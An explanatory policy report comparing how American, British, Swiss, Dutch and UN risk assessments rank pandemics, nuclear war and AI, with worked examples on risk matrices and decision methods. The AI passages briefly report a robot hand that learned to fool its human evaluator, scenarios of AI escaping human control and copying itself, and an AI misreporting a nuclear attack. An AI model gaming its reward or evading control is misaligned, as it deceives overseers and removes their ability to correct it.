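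The nuclear range is wide partly because it mixes different events. The mathematician Martin Hellman estimates the chance of a large-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year, or about 54% by 2100. The tournament's estimates of 4% and 8% by the same date are for a war that kills a tenth of humanity. Willis and colleagues put these in one table, which also seems to misstate Toby Ord's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. It lists 0.01%, but his published figure is about 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%.

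Their summary also lists human extinction as a possible result of nuclear war, but omits the chapter's conclusion that this is very unlikely unless someone designs and uses weapons for that purpose. Willis and colleagues base this conclusion partly on a calculation by the physicist Bernard Feld. One weapon with a megaton of fission yield, exploded at ground level, could spread lethal fallout over about 2,500 square kilometres, so about 60,000 of them would cover all the land on Earth. Even then, people in good shelters might survive. The world's stockpile peaked at roughly 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, but most had yields far below a megaton.

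Willis and colleagues charted 13 cases by the geographic reach of their consequences and the quality of the evidence, using their own qualitative judgement to place each one. They split some hazards into separate cases because the evidence differed, as with natural pandemics, which have much better evidence than intentional ones. The chart leaves out probability, so it doesn't rank the hazards by size. It helps governments choose a kind of response. They can write ordinary emergency plans for well-understood dangers, while poorly understood ones call for research and for plans that can change.

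### How the assessment treats AI

Willis and colleagues give AI its own chapter but treat it mainly as something that worsens other hazards. They reason that AI, unlike an asteroid or a virus, has no physical effect by itself. Harm could come from people who use AI to cause a catastrophe, or from AI systems that influence important decisions in unintended ways.

They give a laboratory example of the unintended kind, in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using a person's approval as the reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grasp. Willis and colleagues worry about similar failures in more serious settings. An AI system could wrongly report an incoming nuclear attack to a leader who then orders retaliation. A government could also start a war because it overestimated AI's ability to find all of the enemy's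 missiles.

This treatment affects any ranking. If AI raised the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 1.2%, the American approach would assign the extra 0.2 percentage points to nuclear war, and counting them under AI as well would count them twice. An analyst who instead asked how much harm would disappear without AI would assign them to AI. Both approaches are valid, but AI's total from one can't be meaningfully compared with nuclear war's total from the other.

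The chapter also covers a takeover by AI systems that people can't control. Willis and colleagues give no probability for it, calling its likelihood over a century "unknowable". They write that there is "no compelling evidence" that it could happen in the next 30 years, and describe such scenarios as thought exercises in philosophical circles.

That judgement was weakly supported even in 2024. The footnote for the 30-year claim cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether language models gain new abilities suddenly. Neither subject settles whether people could lose control of AI by the 2050s. The judgement also fits badly with the warning about low confidence, because a reader can easily take "no compelling evidence" to mean "unlikely". The break-ins described in the section on AI have since added some empirical evidence, though they are far from a takeover.

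Willis and colleagues quote surveys in which AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at a few per cent. They treat these figures as an indication of what the field believes and as a reason for more research, not as their own estimates.

### Decision-making under deep uncertainty

A government can compare possible measures even when nobody can agree on the probabilities. Willis and colleagues recommend decision-making under deep uncertainty, a set of methods for finding measures that work acceptably in many possible futures. The assessment's definition of deep uncertainty, which co-author Robert Lempert helped to write, also covers disagreement about how to value the outcomes.

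In outline, planners would:

1. List the measures they could take, including combinations.
2. Describe a wide range of futures, including ones they think unlikely.
3. Estimate how well each measure would work in each future.
4. Look for futures in which a measure fails badly, then change it and test it again.
5. Decide in advance what new evidence would make them change course.

Suppose a government can afford one of two measures, and exactly one of three disasters will happen by 2055. This table gives invented figures for the lives each choice would save, in millions. The last row assumes that half the money buys half the benefit.

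| Measure | AI escapes human control | Severe pandemic | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling AI | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Stores of food and medical equipment | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Half the budget on each | 25 | 10 | 20 |

An official who wants to save the most lives in expectation needs to know how likely each disaster is. If the chances of the three disasters are 60%, 20% and 20%, the research saves 24 million lives in expectation and the stores save 18 million. If they are 20%, 50% and 30%, the research saves 8 million and the stores save 24 million. Two officials who agree on every number in the table could therefore make opposite choices if they disagree about the probabilities.

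Another rule uses regret, which is the number of extra lives that the best measure for the actual future would have saved. The largest possible regret is 40 million lives for the research (if there is a nuclear war), 30 million for the stores (if AI escapes control), and 20 million for the split budget. An official who wants to limit the largest possible regret would split the money, and would not need to agree with anyone on the probabilities. This is a simple case of the portfolio that Willis and colleagues recommend, in which some measures help against many hazards and others are specific to one.

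The method still depends on judgements that people can dispute. If the research would save 100 million lives instead of 40 million, the largest regret becomes 90 million for the stores, 45 million for the split budget and 40 million for the research, so the research becomes the best choice by this method. An official who insisted on saving some lives in every future would still reject the research. The choice of futures also matters, because leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

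### Do budgets force a ranking anyway?

A government with a fixed budget has to put some things ahead of others, whatever method it uses. In 2016, well before the Act, officials at the Department of Homeland Security asked RAND to identify the greatest risks to the country and help the department set priorities, according to RAND (2018), which describes the resulting method. RAND does not release the companion volume, which summarizes the individual hazards, to the general public.

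Willis and colleagues could reply that setting a budget requires ranking measures, and that this ranking can differ greatly from a ranking of hazards. For example, they found no credible way to prevent a supervolcanic eruption, so even a very high probability of one would not justify spending much on prevention. They marked response and recovery after an AI catastrophe as "not applicable", because nobody knows what there would be to recover from. That seems too strict, since food stores and backup power would help after many kinds of disaster, including some that AI might cause.

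Officials may also need to know only whether a probability is above or below a threshold, as in the break-even calculation in the section on AI. In the example, if a pandemic and a nuclear war are equally likely, the research saves more expected lives than the stores whenever the AI disaster has more than a 50% chance. But if reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, as the published odds of AI catastrophe do for many real decisions, someone has to choose between the estimates. The objection is right to that extent, because scenario methods narrow the argument about probabilities and sometimes settle it, but can't always avoid it.

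### Since 2024

The U.S. Code text that the Government Publishing Office certified in June 2025 contains no amendments to the Act's definitions or reporting requirements. Under those requirements, the next assessment is due by December 2033. A ten-year interval is reasonable for asteroids and supervolcanoes but very long for AI. In discussing biological weapons, Willis and colleagues relied on a 2023 study which found that language models misunderstood important steps. That finding is weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

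Policies they discussed have changed as well. They described President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a step towards safety standards, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. They also warned that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, might have no replacement. Its agreed extension ran until 4 February 2026.

RAND has continued to study AI separately. Its web page *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* lists a September 2026 paper on American strategy for artificial superintelligence. The page describes a growing number of experts who believe superintelligence is possible, a marked change of tone from the "thought exercises" of 2024. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) suggest that decision-makers concentrate on promising approaches that don't need the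 federal government, and propose disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers as near-term improvements. Both papers deal with how to respond to AI, and neither updates the 2024 comparison with the other five hazards.

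## The United Kingdom's National Risk Register

RAND's assessment gave no likelihood of its own for nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. The British government gives most of the hazards it publishes a likelihood band and an impact band, and plots them on a single risk matrix. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other government departments, published the latest edition of its register, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026.

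The register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document for ministries and local emergency planners. A government department or agency takes responsibility for each risk and estimates its likelihood and impact. Experts from universities, industry and charities then challenge those estimates. Officials keep some sensitive risks out of the public version and merge others into groups. According to the Cabinet Office's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the new edition has 95 entries, including pandemics, terrorist attacks, power failures and heavy snow.

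### How officials score a hazard

The fullest account of the method is in the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025), and the 2026 guide keeps its main elements. Officials work in four steps:

1. They write a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the hazard after they have discarded highly unlikely ones.
2. They estimate the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for attacks, because attackers' plans can change quickly.
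3. They score the harm from 0 to 5 under seven headings: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, people's behaviour and international relations.
4. They combine the seven scores into one impact score from 1 to 5 and plot it against the likelihood.

For attacks, officials base the likelihood on what the attackers intend, what they can do, and how vulnerable their targets are. They then assign the likelihood to one of five bands. The last two columns of this table convert each band into a yearly chance.

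| Likelihood score | Chance within the period | Yearly chance, accidents and natural hazards | Yearly chance, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.04% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1–5.6% | 2.5–13% |
| 5 | over 25% | over 5.6% | over 13% |

The Cabinet Office presents the common scale as a way to compare risks like for like, but readers first have to correct for the different periods the likelihoods cover. A cyberattack with a 10% chance in two years has a yearly chance of about 5%, and a flood with a 10% chance in five years has a yearly chance of about 2%, but both get a likelihood score of 4.

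The bands' labels can also mislead. The 2026 guide describes a 5–25% likelihood as "High", while the British intelligence agencies' standard vocabulary, which officials use when they assess attacks, describes the same range as "highly unlikely". Neither label is wrong, since a one in ten chance is high for a national catastrophe but low for an ordinary forecast.

The Cabinet Office gives no formula for the fourth step. According to the 2025 edition, officials "combine" the seven scores, and according to the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences drive the overall score. A hazard that scores 5 under one heading and 1 under the other six would get an overall score of 5 if officials took the highest score, but about 1.6 if they took the average.

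### Where pandemics and nuclear weapons stand

The table compares the last two editions. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Entry | January 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Catastrophic, 5–25% | Catastrophic, 5–25% |
| Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies | Significant, 5–25% | Significant, 1–5% |
| Larger-scale CBRN attack | Catastrophic, under 5% | Catastrophic, under 1% |
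| Medium-scale CBRN attack | Moderate, 5–25% | Significant, 1–5% |
| Smaller-scale CBRN attack | Limited, 5–25% | Limited, 5–25% |

Pandemics and a failure of the water supply have the highest combination of scores in the 2026 edition. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from BCI, a professional body for business continuity planners, lists these two as the most severe risks in the register.

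The pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. In the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office added that 4% of those people would need hospital care and 2.5% would die if nobody took measures against the disease. In a UK population of about 69 million, that would be 1.4 million hospital patients and about 860,000 deaths. A pandemic that killed the same share of people everywhere would kill roughly 100 million, and the chance of that in five years is only about 3% on the simulated curve from the section on pandemics. The register's band is higher partly because it leaves out the vaccines and control measures that the simulation includes.

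The nuclear entries are harder to interpret. *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, an entry in the online version of the Cabinet Office's 2023 edition, defines miscalculation as a state launching a nuclear strike because it misread another state's intentions, for example by wrongly believing that an attack was imminent. The entry excludes Britain's allies, so it leaves out any war between Russia and the United States. The obvious remaining case is a war between India and Pakistan.

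The entry's likelihood fell by one band between the two editions, and the 2026 guide doesn't explain why. The lower estimate is surprising because India and Pakistan fought each other with aircraft and missiles in May 2025. If officials use the five-year period for this entry, the new band means a yearly chance of 0.2% to 1%, which overlaps the top of Alfano's range of 0.03% to 0.4% for the years since 1991.

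Officials base the impact score mainly on effects within Britain, even when the event happens abroad. In Xia and colleagues' smaller scenario of a war between India and Pakistan, the 27 million direct deaths alone would come to about 1.6 billion DALYs, more than the Lancet Commission's threshold for a major catastrophic threat. Yet in the register, a nuclear war of this kind has a lower impact score than the loss of drinking water in Britain. This is defensible for a document that helps British emergency services plan, but it means nobody can use the register to rank hazards by their worldwide effects.

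The register gives no separate score for a nuclear attack on Britain. Its CBRN entries group several kinds of attack, and the 2025 edition gives each group the average score of its scenarios. A nuclear bomb in a British city would presumably be among the least likely and deadliest of these, but its own score can't be worked out from the average. The register's contents don't list a nuclear attack by another state, and the Cabinet Office acknowledges that the register leaves out some highly sensitive subjects. The nuclear war that would kill the most British people is therefore either only in the classified assessment or in neither document.

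### A top band with no upper limit

Most of the register's comparisons depend on the impact scale, which the 2025 edition illustrates with these thresholds for deaths and economic cost:

| Impact score | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
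| 5, catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The upper limit of each band for deaths is about five times that of the band below, except that the top band has no upper limit. An industrial disaster that killed 1,200 people, a pandemic that killed 860,000 and an event that killed everyone in the country would all score 5 for deaths. If the scale continued in five-fold steps, the pandemic would score 9 and the death of the whole population would score 11.

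The lowest likelihood band has the same problem. If the risk of extinction from AI is constant until 2100, the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.03% in five years, and the AI specialists' 3% to about 0.2%. Both are at or below the upper edge of the lowest band, which would also include a hazard with a one in a billion chance. Extinction from AI would therefore appear on the matrix close to a civil nuclear accident, which the 2025 edition also scores as catastrophic and very unlikely.

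Extinction would never appear on the risk matrix, because officials discard highly unlikely versions of each hazard before scoring. A pandemic far worse than the chosen scenario therefore has no effect on the score. This suits emergency planning, since a hospital that prepared for the worst conceivable outbreak would have no resources left for ordinary patients. But for hazards with heavy tails, discarding the unlikely versions also removes the outcomes that may account for most of the expected loss.

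The scores can also change greatly when officials reassess a risk. The impact score for a failure of the water supply rose from 1 in January 2025 to 5 eighteen months later, because further analysis had shown much larger effects on essential services. The score changed this much even though Britain has a long record of water failures and detailed knowledge of how its pipes and pumps work. Scores for hazards with no record are likely to be less reliable.

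### Why AI is not on the matrix

The British government classes risks as acute or chronic. An acute risk, such as a flood or a bombing, is a distinct event that calls for an emergency response. A chronic risk, such as climate change, is a long-running pressure that gradually damages the economy, security or way of life. The public register contains only acute risks.

The register included chronic risks until 2020, and officials tried to score them by the same method. Under internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials were to describe the worst case for a chronic risk as an increase or decrease in the risk over a stated period. The government later decided that such scores didn't work well for slow, spreading problems, and moved chronic risks to a separate process based on trends and the links between risks instead of scores for likelihood and impact.

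The 2025 edition lists "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence" among 26 chronic risks. Its examples of these impacts are an increase in harmful misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness, neither of which involves mass deaths. *Chronic risks analysis*, the UK government's first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks, was published in July 2025 and covers the same 26 risks.

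In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis (2026), replying for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence*, said the register already mentions AI as a chronic risk. He said loss-of-control scenarios are in a separate AI risk register, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which covers national security, defence, the economy and society. He gave no likelihood or impact for these scenarios.

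The July 2026 edition kept this arrangement, and AI still has no entry of its own on the matrix. But departments must now show how chronic risks, including AI, worsen the acute risks they are responsible for. The government also added seven risks, including cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water systems and the police. *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), the Cabinet Office's press release for the new edition, links these cyberattacks to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI.

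The three new cyberattack entries do not have especially high scores. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, each has a moderate impact and a 5–25% likelihood. A moderate impact can mean up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. Another new entry covers a widespread digital failure, like the faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled computers worldwide in July 2024. Officials put its likelihood anywhere from 1% to over 25% and its impact from moderate to catastrophic.

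In the register, as in RAND's assessment, any harm that AI adds to another hazard counts under that hazard. An attack with an AI-designed virus, for example, would count as a CBRN attack. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* reports that the director general of MI5, the domestic security service, has said AI is "supercharging" risks ranging from cyberattacks to the development of biological weapons.

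AI could therefore contribute to many high scores, but the matrix wouldn't show its total contribution. To calculate it, officials would have to estimate each entry twice, with and without AI, and add up the differences. The 2026 guide doesn't describe this calculation.

### What risk matrices can get wrong

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the best-known objections to this kind of chart in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that a matrix can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. The British bands make it easy to construct an example with two invented hazards over the same five years:

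| Hazard | Chance | Deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 250 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| B | 24% | 190 | 4 | 3 | 46 |

Hazard B causes three times as many expected deaths as hazard A, but a reader of the matrix would rank A first because it has a higher impact score and the same likelihood score. This ranking is wrong because A is just above the bottom of both its bands, while B is near the top of both of its.

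Two hazards in the same cell can differ even more. In the cell for a 5–25% likelihood and a significant impact, expected deaths range from about 10 to 250. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He also showed that matrices can be "worse than useless", performing worse than chance, when more severe hazards tend to be less likely. This is usually the case, as in the pandemic record, where larger outbreaks are rarer.

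Errors in the top row can be almost any size. A hazard with a 6% chance of killing 1,200 people has 72 expected deaths and belongs in the same cell as a pandemic. One with a 0.15% chance of killing 10 million people belongs three likelihood bands lower, though its 15,000 expected deaths are about 200 times as many. Someone who compared this report's three hazards by their positions on a matrix could make an error this large without noticing.

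The Cabinet Office's method reduces some of these faults. Both scales are roughly logarithmic, with each step up multiplying the likelihood or the deaths by about five. A reader can treat one step up in impact as roughly offsetting one step down in likelihood, at least away from the edges of the matrix. The 2025 edition also gives a confidence rating and draws lines around each point to show the uncertainty in its position. The government doesn't use the matrix to compute expected deaths, so it avoids the mistake Cox describes unless planners treat a hazard's position as its priority.

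Planners can easily do that, however, because the Cabinet Office says the matrix enables users to compare risks. Cox's objection also raises the question of why anyone needs the scores. Officials already have a percentage and a scenario before they convert these to scores from 1 to 5. For a pandemic, they could publish "5–25% in five years, with up to about 860,000 deaths if nobody responds", which implies no more precision than the bands. The conversion loses information but produces a chart that fits on one page.

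### What reviewers have said about the method

COVID-19 showed how much can depend on the choice of scenario. Before 2023, the register's worst case for a pandemic was an illness like influenza. Officials assumed that a plan for influenza would also work for other airborne diseases. In its first report, in July 2024, the public inquiry into the pandemic found that the government had relied too heavily on this one scenario. It recommended that officials assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk and pay more attention to preventing emergencies as well as coping with them.

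The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the classified method for the government in 2021, had also wanted officials to consider several scenarios for a risk and to look further ahead. A House of Lords committee on extreme risks reported later that year that the system gave too little weight to unlikely events with very large effects.

The government has accepted part of this criticism. The Cabinet Office says it now uses multiple and varied scenarios, and officials can update a risk whenever the evidence changes instead of waiting for the next full review. Since the 2023 edition, the pandemic scenario has covered known and unknown pathogens. Health officials have also started to compare diseases in more detail. In June 2026 the UK Health Security Agency published its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which covers direct effects on health, pressure on health care, and social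 and economic effects. The agency says there was previously no overall comparison of the health risks it has to consider.

Other reviewers object that officials score each hazard as if it happened alone. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) calls the country's resilience plans largely out of date because they deal with one emergency at a time rather than several that overlap or trigger each other. If a pandemic and a major water failure were independent, the published bands would imply a 0.25% to 6% chance of both within five years. The real chance could be higher, because a pandemic keeps engineers at home, which makes a water failure more likely.

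This criticism affects AI and nuclear war more than most hazards, because the worst scenarios for both involve chains of failures. In Xia and colleagues' study, famine follows from fires, cold and the end of food trade. RAND's example of an AI system that wrongly reports an incoming attack combines a software error with a nuclear crisis, which the British register lists as separate entries.

### The case for planning by scenario

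The Cabinet Office calls the register a planning tool, not a prediction, and the government's main defence of it is that it isn't meant to settle which hazard is biggest. Officials choose scenarios that represent the range of possible emergencies, then prepare for consequences that many of them share, such as mass casualties, contaminated ground or power cuts. A hospital needs the same backup generators whether a storm, a foreign state or an AI system has cut off its power.

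This argument is strong for emergency response, where precise probabilities matter less than they do in a ranking by DALYs. If ten scenarios all require generators, an error in the likelihood of any one of them hardly changes how many generators to buy. Shared preparations also help with hazards that nobody has thought of, because the stockpiles and trained teams already exist when those hazards occur.

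It works much less well for prevention, which depends on the cause. Generators, for example, don't stop anyone from releasing a virus or launching a missile. Losing control of an AI system might also require measures that plans for storms or pandemics don't include, such as finding copies of a model that had spread to other computers, or deciding which data centres to shut down and who has the authority to order it.

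Supporters of a loss-of-control entry can point out that the register already includes events that have never happened. Officials give nuclear miscalculation a likelihood band, although no state has launched a nuclear strike by mistake. An AI entry would also oblige a department to publish a scenario that outside experts could challenge. The government defines an acute risk as a distinct incident that begins on a particular day, and the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, described in the section on AI, show that AI systems can cause such incidents.

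The time limit is another reason for leaving it out. In *Climate Change*, an answer about climate tipping points, Dan Jarvis (2025) explained that the register concentrates on emergencies likely in the next two to five years. Someone who expects the main danger from AI in the late 2030s could agree that it is severe and still think it belongs elsewhere. The limit doesn't exclude every AI scenario, though. In November 2026, according to the National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber chief*, the centre's head warned that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, the same period officials use for scoring attacks.

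An entry for loss of control would probably describe something much smaller than the events in the 2022 tournament, because the rules require officials to discard highly unlikely versions of a risk. The scenario might be a group of AI agents that disrupts banks and hospitals for two weeks before engineers stop it. Its score would then resemble the one for digital failure, with a similarly wide range. Emergency planners could use such an entry, but it would not show whether AI or nuclear war is more likely to end humanity.

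## How other countries' risk assessments place the three hazards

The British register gives each hazard two scores and does not combine them. Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection (FOCP, or OFPP in French) analyses 44 hazards and, for those not caused deliberately, estimates a single expected loss in Swiss francs a year. The February 2026 edition of its *Rapport sur l'analyse nationale des risques* ranks pandemics first, at about CHF 8.8 billion a year, and a long electricity shortage second.

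### How Switzerland prices a pandemic

Between six and 25 experts attend the workshop for each hazard. FOCP's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) explains how they turn a scenario into money. For a pandemic, the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Describe the event. A new influenza virus infects 25% of the population, of whom 1% need hospital care and 0.2% die. In a country of about nine million, that means 2.25 million infections, 22,500 hospital patients and 4,500 deaths.
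2. Price the deaths. Each one counts as CHF 7.4 million, the Swiss value of a statistical life, so 4,500 deaths come to CHF 33 billion.
3. Price the illness, at CHF 500,000 for a life-threatening case, CHF 50,000 for another serious case and CHF 1,500 for a minor one. This adds about CHF 5.5 billion.
4. Price ten other kinds of damage, such as lost output and shortages of essential goods. The office puts the total for a pandemic between CHF 100 billion and CHF 300 billion.
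5. Divide by the average time between such events, about 30 years. A result of CHF 8.8 billion a year implies a total of about CHF 264 billion.

Deaths and illness therefore make up only about 15% of the loss. Most of the rest is economic damage and shortages, which a DALY total would leave out. The monetary measure also values every death at CHF 7.4 million regardless of age, while in DALYs a death at 20 counts for five times as much as a death at 80.

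The method also puts a price on harms other than death. A day without medicines counts as CHF 500 per person, so 40 years without them cost as much as one death. For harms with no natural price, the experts choose a grade of severity and use the average cost of property damage of the same grade. On this scale, the lasting occupation of a significant part of Switzerland and an irreversible loss of the country's reputation abroad each cost CHF 87 billion, about as much as 12,000 deaths. The FOCP admits that there is "no scientific basis" for the weights it gives to different kinds of shortage.

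The choice of scenario matters at least as much as the prices. The Swiss frequency of once in 30 years gives a 16% chance of a pandemic within five years, which fits the British band of 5–25%. But the British scenario, in which nobody takes measures against the disease, kills 1.25% of the population, 25 times the 0.05% in the Swiss scenario. With the British death rate and the Swiss frequency, deaths alone would cost Switzerland about CHF 28 billion a year, three times the present figure for all damage.

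### War and AI in the Swiss analysis

FOCP's *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026) covers 44 hazards but not nuclear war. The closest entries are a "dirty bomb" that spreads radioactive material, an attack on a nuclear transport, an accident at a power plant, and armed conflict. In the armed conflict scenario, a war between great powers draws in Switzerland's neighbours. Missile attacks and sabotage follow, and then an enemy occupies a border region for three to four months. The FOCP estimates that this would do more damage than any other hazard, including a pandemic.

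Armed conflict is still not ranked by expected loss. The office doesn't estimate frequencies for deliberate acts, because attackers change their plans and there are too few cases to count. Instead, experts give each act a plausibility from 1 to 5, the average of one score for intent and ability and another for feasibility. The office plots these hazards on a second chart in *Risk matrix and hazard files* (FOCP, 2026) and warns that plausibility and frequency can't be compared. British officials do give attacks a percentage likelihood.

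Because of this caution, the Swiss charts can't be used to decide whether war or pandemics should rank higher. Suppose the war would cost CHF 1 trillion, an invented figure. Its expected loss would equal the pandemic's if it happened once in 114 years. Only someone who thinks an invasion is more likely than that would put war first.

Neither chart has a scenario that fits an engineered pandemic, in which an artificial virus spreads around the world. In the scenario for an attack with viruses, someone releases smallpox at a trade fair, and there are no new cases after 90 days. In the laboratory accident, a SARS virus infects many people but does not spread out of control. The entry for pandemics covers a new influenza virus.

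AI isn't among the 44 hazards either. The OFPP discusses it as part of a long-term trend in which AI, robotics and biotechnology develop together. It expects automation to make power grids and similar systems easier to monitor but more exposed to failures and targeted cyberattacks. The office also charts how five trends, including digitalisation and autonomous robots, could change nine of the hazards, but it doesn't list AI separately. In the same edition, it dropped its scenario for a data centre outage, which it no longer considers critical.

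### Weighted criteria in the Netherlands

Dutch analysts score each scenario's impacts against criteria tied to national interests, such as territory, physical safety, the economy and political stability, and do not convert the impacts to money. The current government-wide assessment is the *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022) by the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network of research institutes and both Dutch intelligence services.

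Scoring avoids the awkward question of what an occupied province costs, but the weights then do the work of the prices. Take two invented hazards, scored out of 100:

- A pandemic scores 80 for physical safety, 0 for territory and 60 for the economy.
- A war scores 50, 90 and 50.

With equal weights, the war scores worse than the pandemic, by 63 to 47. If physical safety has 70% of the weight and the other two criteria have 15% each, the pandemic scores worse, by 65 to 56. A Swiss official could produce the same reversal by assigning a lower monetary value to the harm of an occupation.

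The Dutch assessment is also dated. Analysts finished it in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. In June 2026, Dutch ministers confirmed in the *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) that it was still the basis of a security strategy that runs to 2029. The government has also told parliament that a later trend analysis by the same network found a shift in four domains since 2022. By 2029 the assessment will be seven years old, which may be good enough for floods, but for AI it would predate nearly all the evidence in the section on forecasts.

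### A United Nations list and a comparison

Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) wrote *Hazards with Escalation Potential* for the UN's disaster office and the International Science Council, which had published a standard list of 302 hazards. They looked for hazards that could grow into a global catastrophe, whereas national officials usually start from hazards that could strike their own country. Using a literature review, 254 responses to a survey of specialists and two rounds of consultation, they identified ten, including deadly pandemics, wars between states, and nuclear weapons with the nuclear winter that might follow.

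None of the 302 hazards seemed to relate to AI, so AI could not have been one of the ten. Stauffer and colleagues added it separately, along with climate change, as a process that can create or amplify other hazards.

The table compares the Swiss and UN documents with the British and American ones from the previous two sections.

| Assessment | Scale | Pandemic | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
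| Switzerland (OFPP), February 2026 | Francs a year; plausibility from 1 to 5 for deliberate acts | First, at CHF 8.8 billion a year | Missing; invasion has the greatest damage but no frequency | Part of a trend that affects other hazards |
| United Kingdom (Cabinet Office), July 2026 | Five bands of likelihood and five of impact | Catastrophic, 5–25% in five years | Only a miscalculation that doesn't involve the UK or its allies: significant, 1–5% | Chronic risk, not on the matrix |
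| United States (Willis and colleagues), October 2024 | Four kinds of consequence, no common unit | One like COVID-19 every 25 to 50 years | Published estimates from negligible to over 80% this century | Own chapter, mainly as something that worsens other hazards; no probability |
| United Nations (Stauffer and colleagues), 2023 | List of hazards that could escalate worldwide | On the list | On the list | Not on the list; amplifies other hazards |

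All four assessments treat AI mainly as a cause of other hazards or as a trend, and none gives it a score that readers could compare with a pandemic's.

### What registers leave out

The New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson found in *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk* (2023) that governments rarely justify the assumptions behind their national risk rankings and leave out almost all of the largest risks. Using a demonstration set of risks, they showed that the results change with the time horizon, the discount rate, the choice of scenario and the decision rule. Even under deliberately cautious assumptions, which discounted future harm heavily and counted only people already alive, global catastrophes looked far more important than their absence from national risk registers would suggest.

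A rough calculation with Swiss prices points the same way. An event that killed a tenth of the Swiss population, or 900,000 people, would cost about CHF 6.7 trillion in deaths alone. The 2022 forecasting tournament asked about events that kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Spreading those odds evenly over the years, and assuming that Switzerland would lose the same share as the world, gives:

- for nuclear war, CHF 3.5 billion a year with the superforecasters' odds and CHF 7.1 billion with the specialists';
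- for AI, CHF 1.8 billion and CHF 10.9 billion.

The fourth-ranked hazard in the Swiss analysis, a power cut of several days, has an expected loss of about CHF 260 million a year. AI and nuclear war, which the analysis omits, would both rank above it on any of these odds, and AI would overtake pandemics on the specialists' odds. The comparison raises AI and nuclear war relative to pandemics because it sets their worst versions against a fairly mild pandemic. The price put on a death is also doubtful at this scale, since CHF 6.7 trillion is roughly eight years of Swiss economic output. But the prices would have to be many times too high for either hazard to fall out of the top ten.

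### Why the gaps persist

The purpose of these documents is part of the reason. The FOCP expects its analysis to stay useful for five to ten years and includes only hazards that concern civil protection within Switzerland. As in the British register, events abroad count mainly for their effects at home. One Swiss scenario is a very large volcanic eruption elsewhere in Europe, and its main effect is several days without flights. An eruption of that size can also cool the climate, as Pinatubo did in 1991, and a nuclear war could do so far more severely. No Swiss scenario covers a worldwide failure of harvests. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an analysis of risks to Europe as a whole in 2025, but preparing for emergencies remains mostly a national task.

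Secrecy limits what governments publish about war. In the Swiss method, only the intelligence services judge what an enemy state intends, so outsiders see a plausibility score without the evidence for it. This is reasonable, since publishing the evidence could reveal how the services got it, but it makes the estimate of intent much harder for outside experts to challenge than the damage estimate.

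The choice of experts may matter too. Of the 265 people who worked on the Swiss edition, 180 came from the public sector and 17 from universities and research centres. Few countries have many specialists in global catastrophes to invite. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, found that authors in the United States and Britain wrote roughly 65% of the academic literature on the subject, though they searched only in English.

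Planners also want a scenario they can use. Swiss officials outline three versions of each hazard (significant, major and extreme) and score only the middle one. They describe the extreme version as barely conceivable in Switzerland, and argue that including such events could shift priorities "without offering any concrete benefits for contingency planning". Stauffer and colleagues think leaving out extreme events is the main weakness of present systems, which they say suit events of known frequency and manageable severity. As with the British register, this approach suits emergency planning but leaves a government with no figure to compare with the cost of preventing the extreme version.

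The Swiss list includes a dirty bomb in a city square, which has never happened, and a solar storm stronger than any that modern power grids have faced, so a lack of precedent doesn't explain the absence of AI. For the bomb and the storm, experts could describe what would happen from the first hour to the recovery and then estimate the cost. Nobody has agreed on such a sequence for an AI system that escapes human control, so the workshop would have nothing to price.
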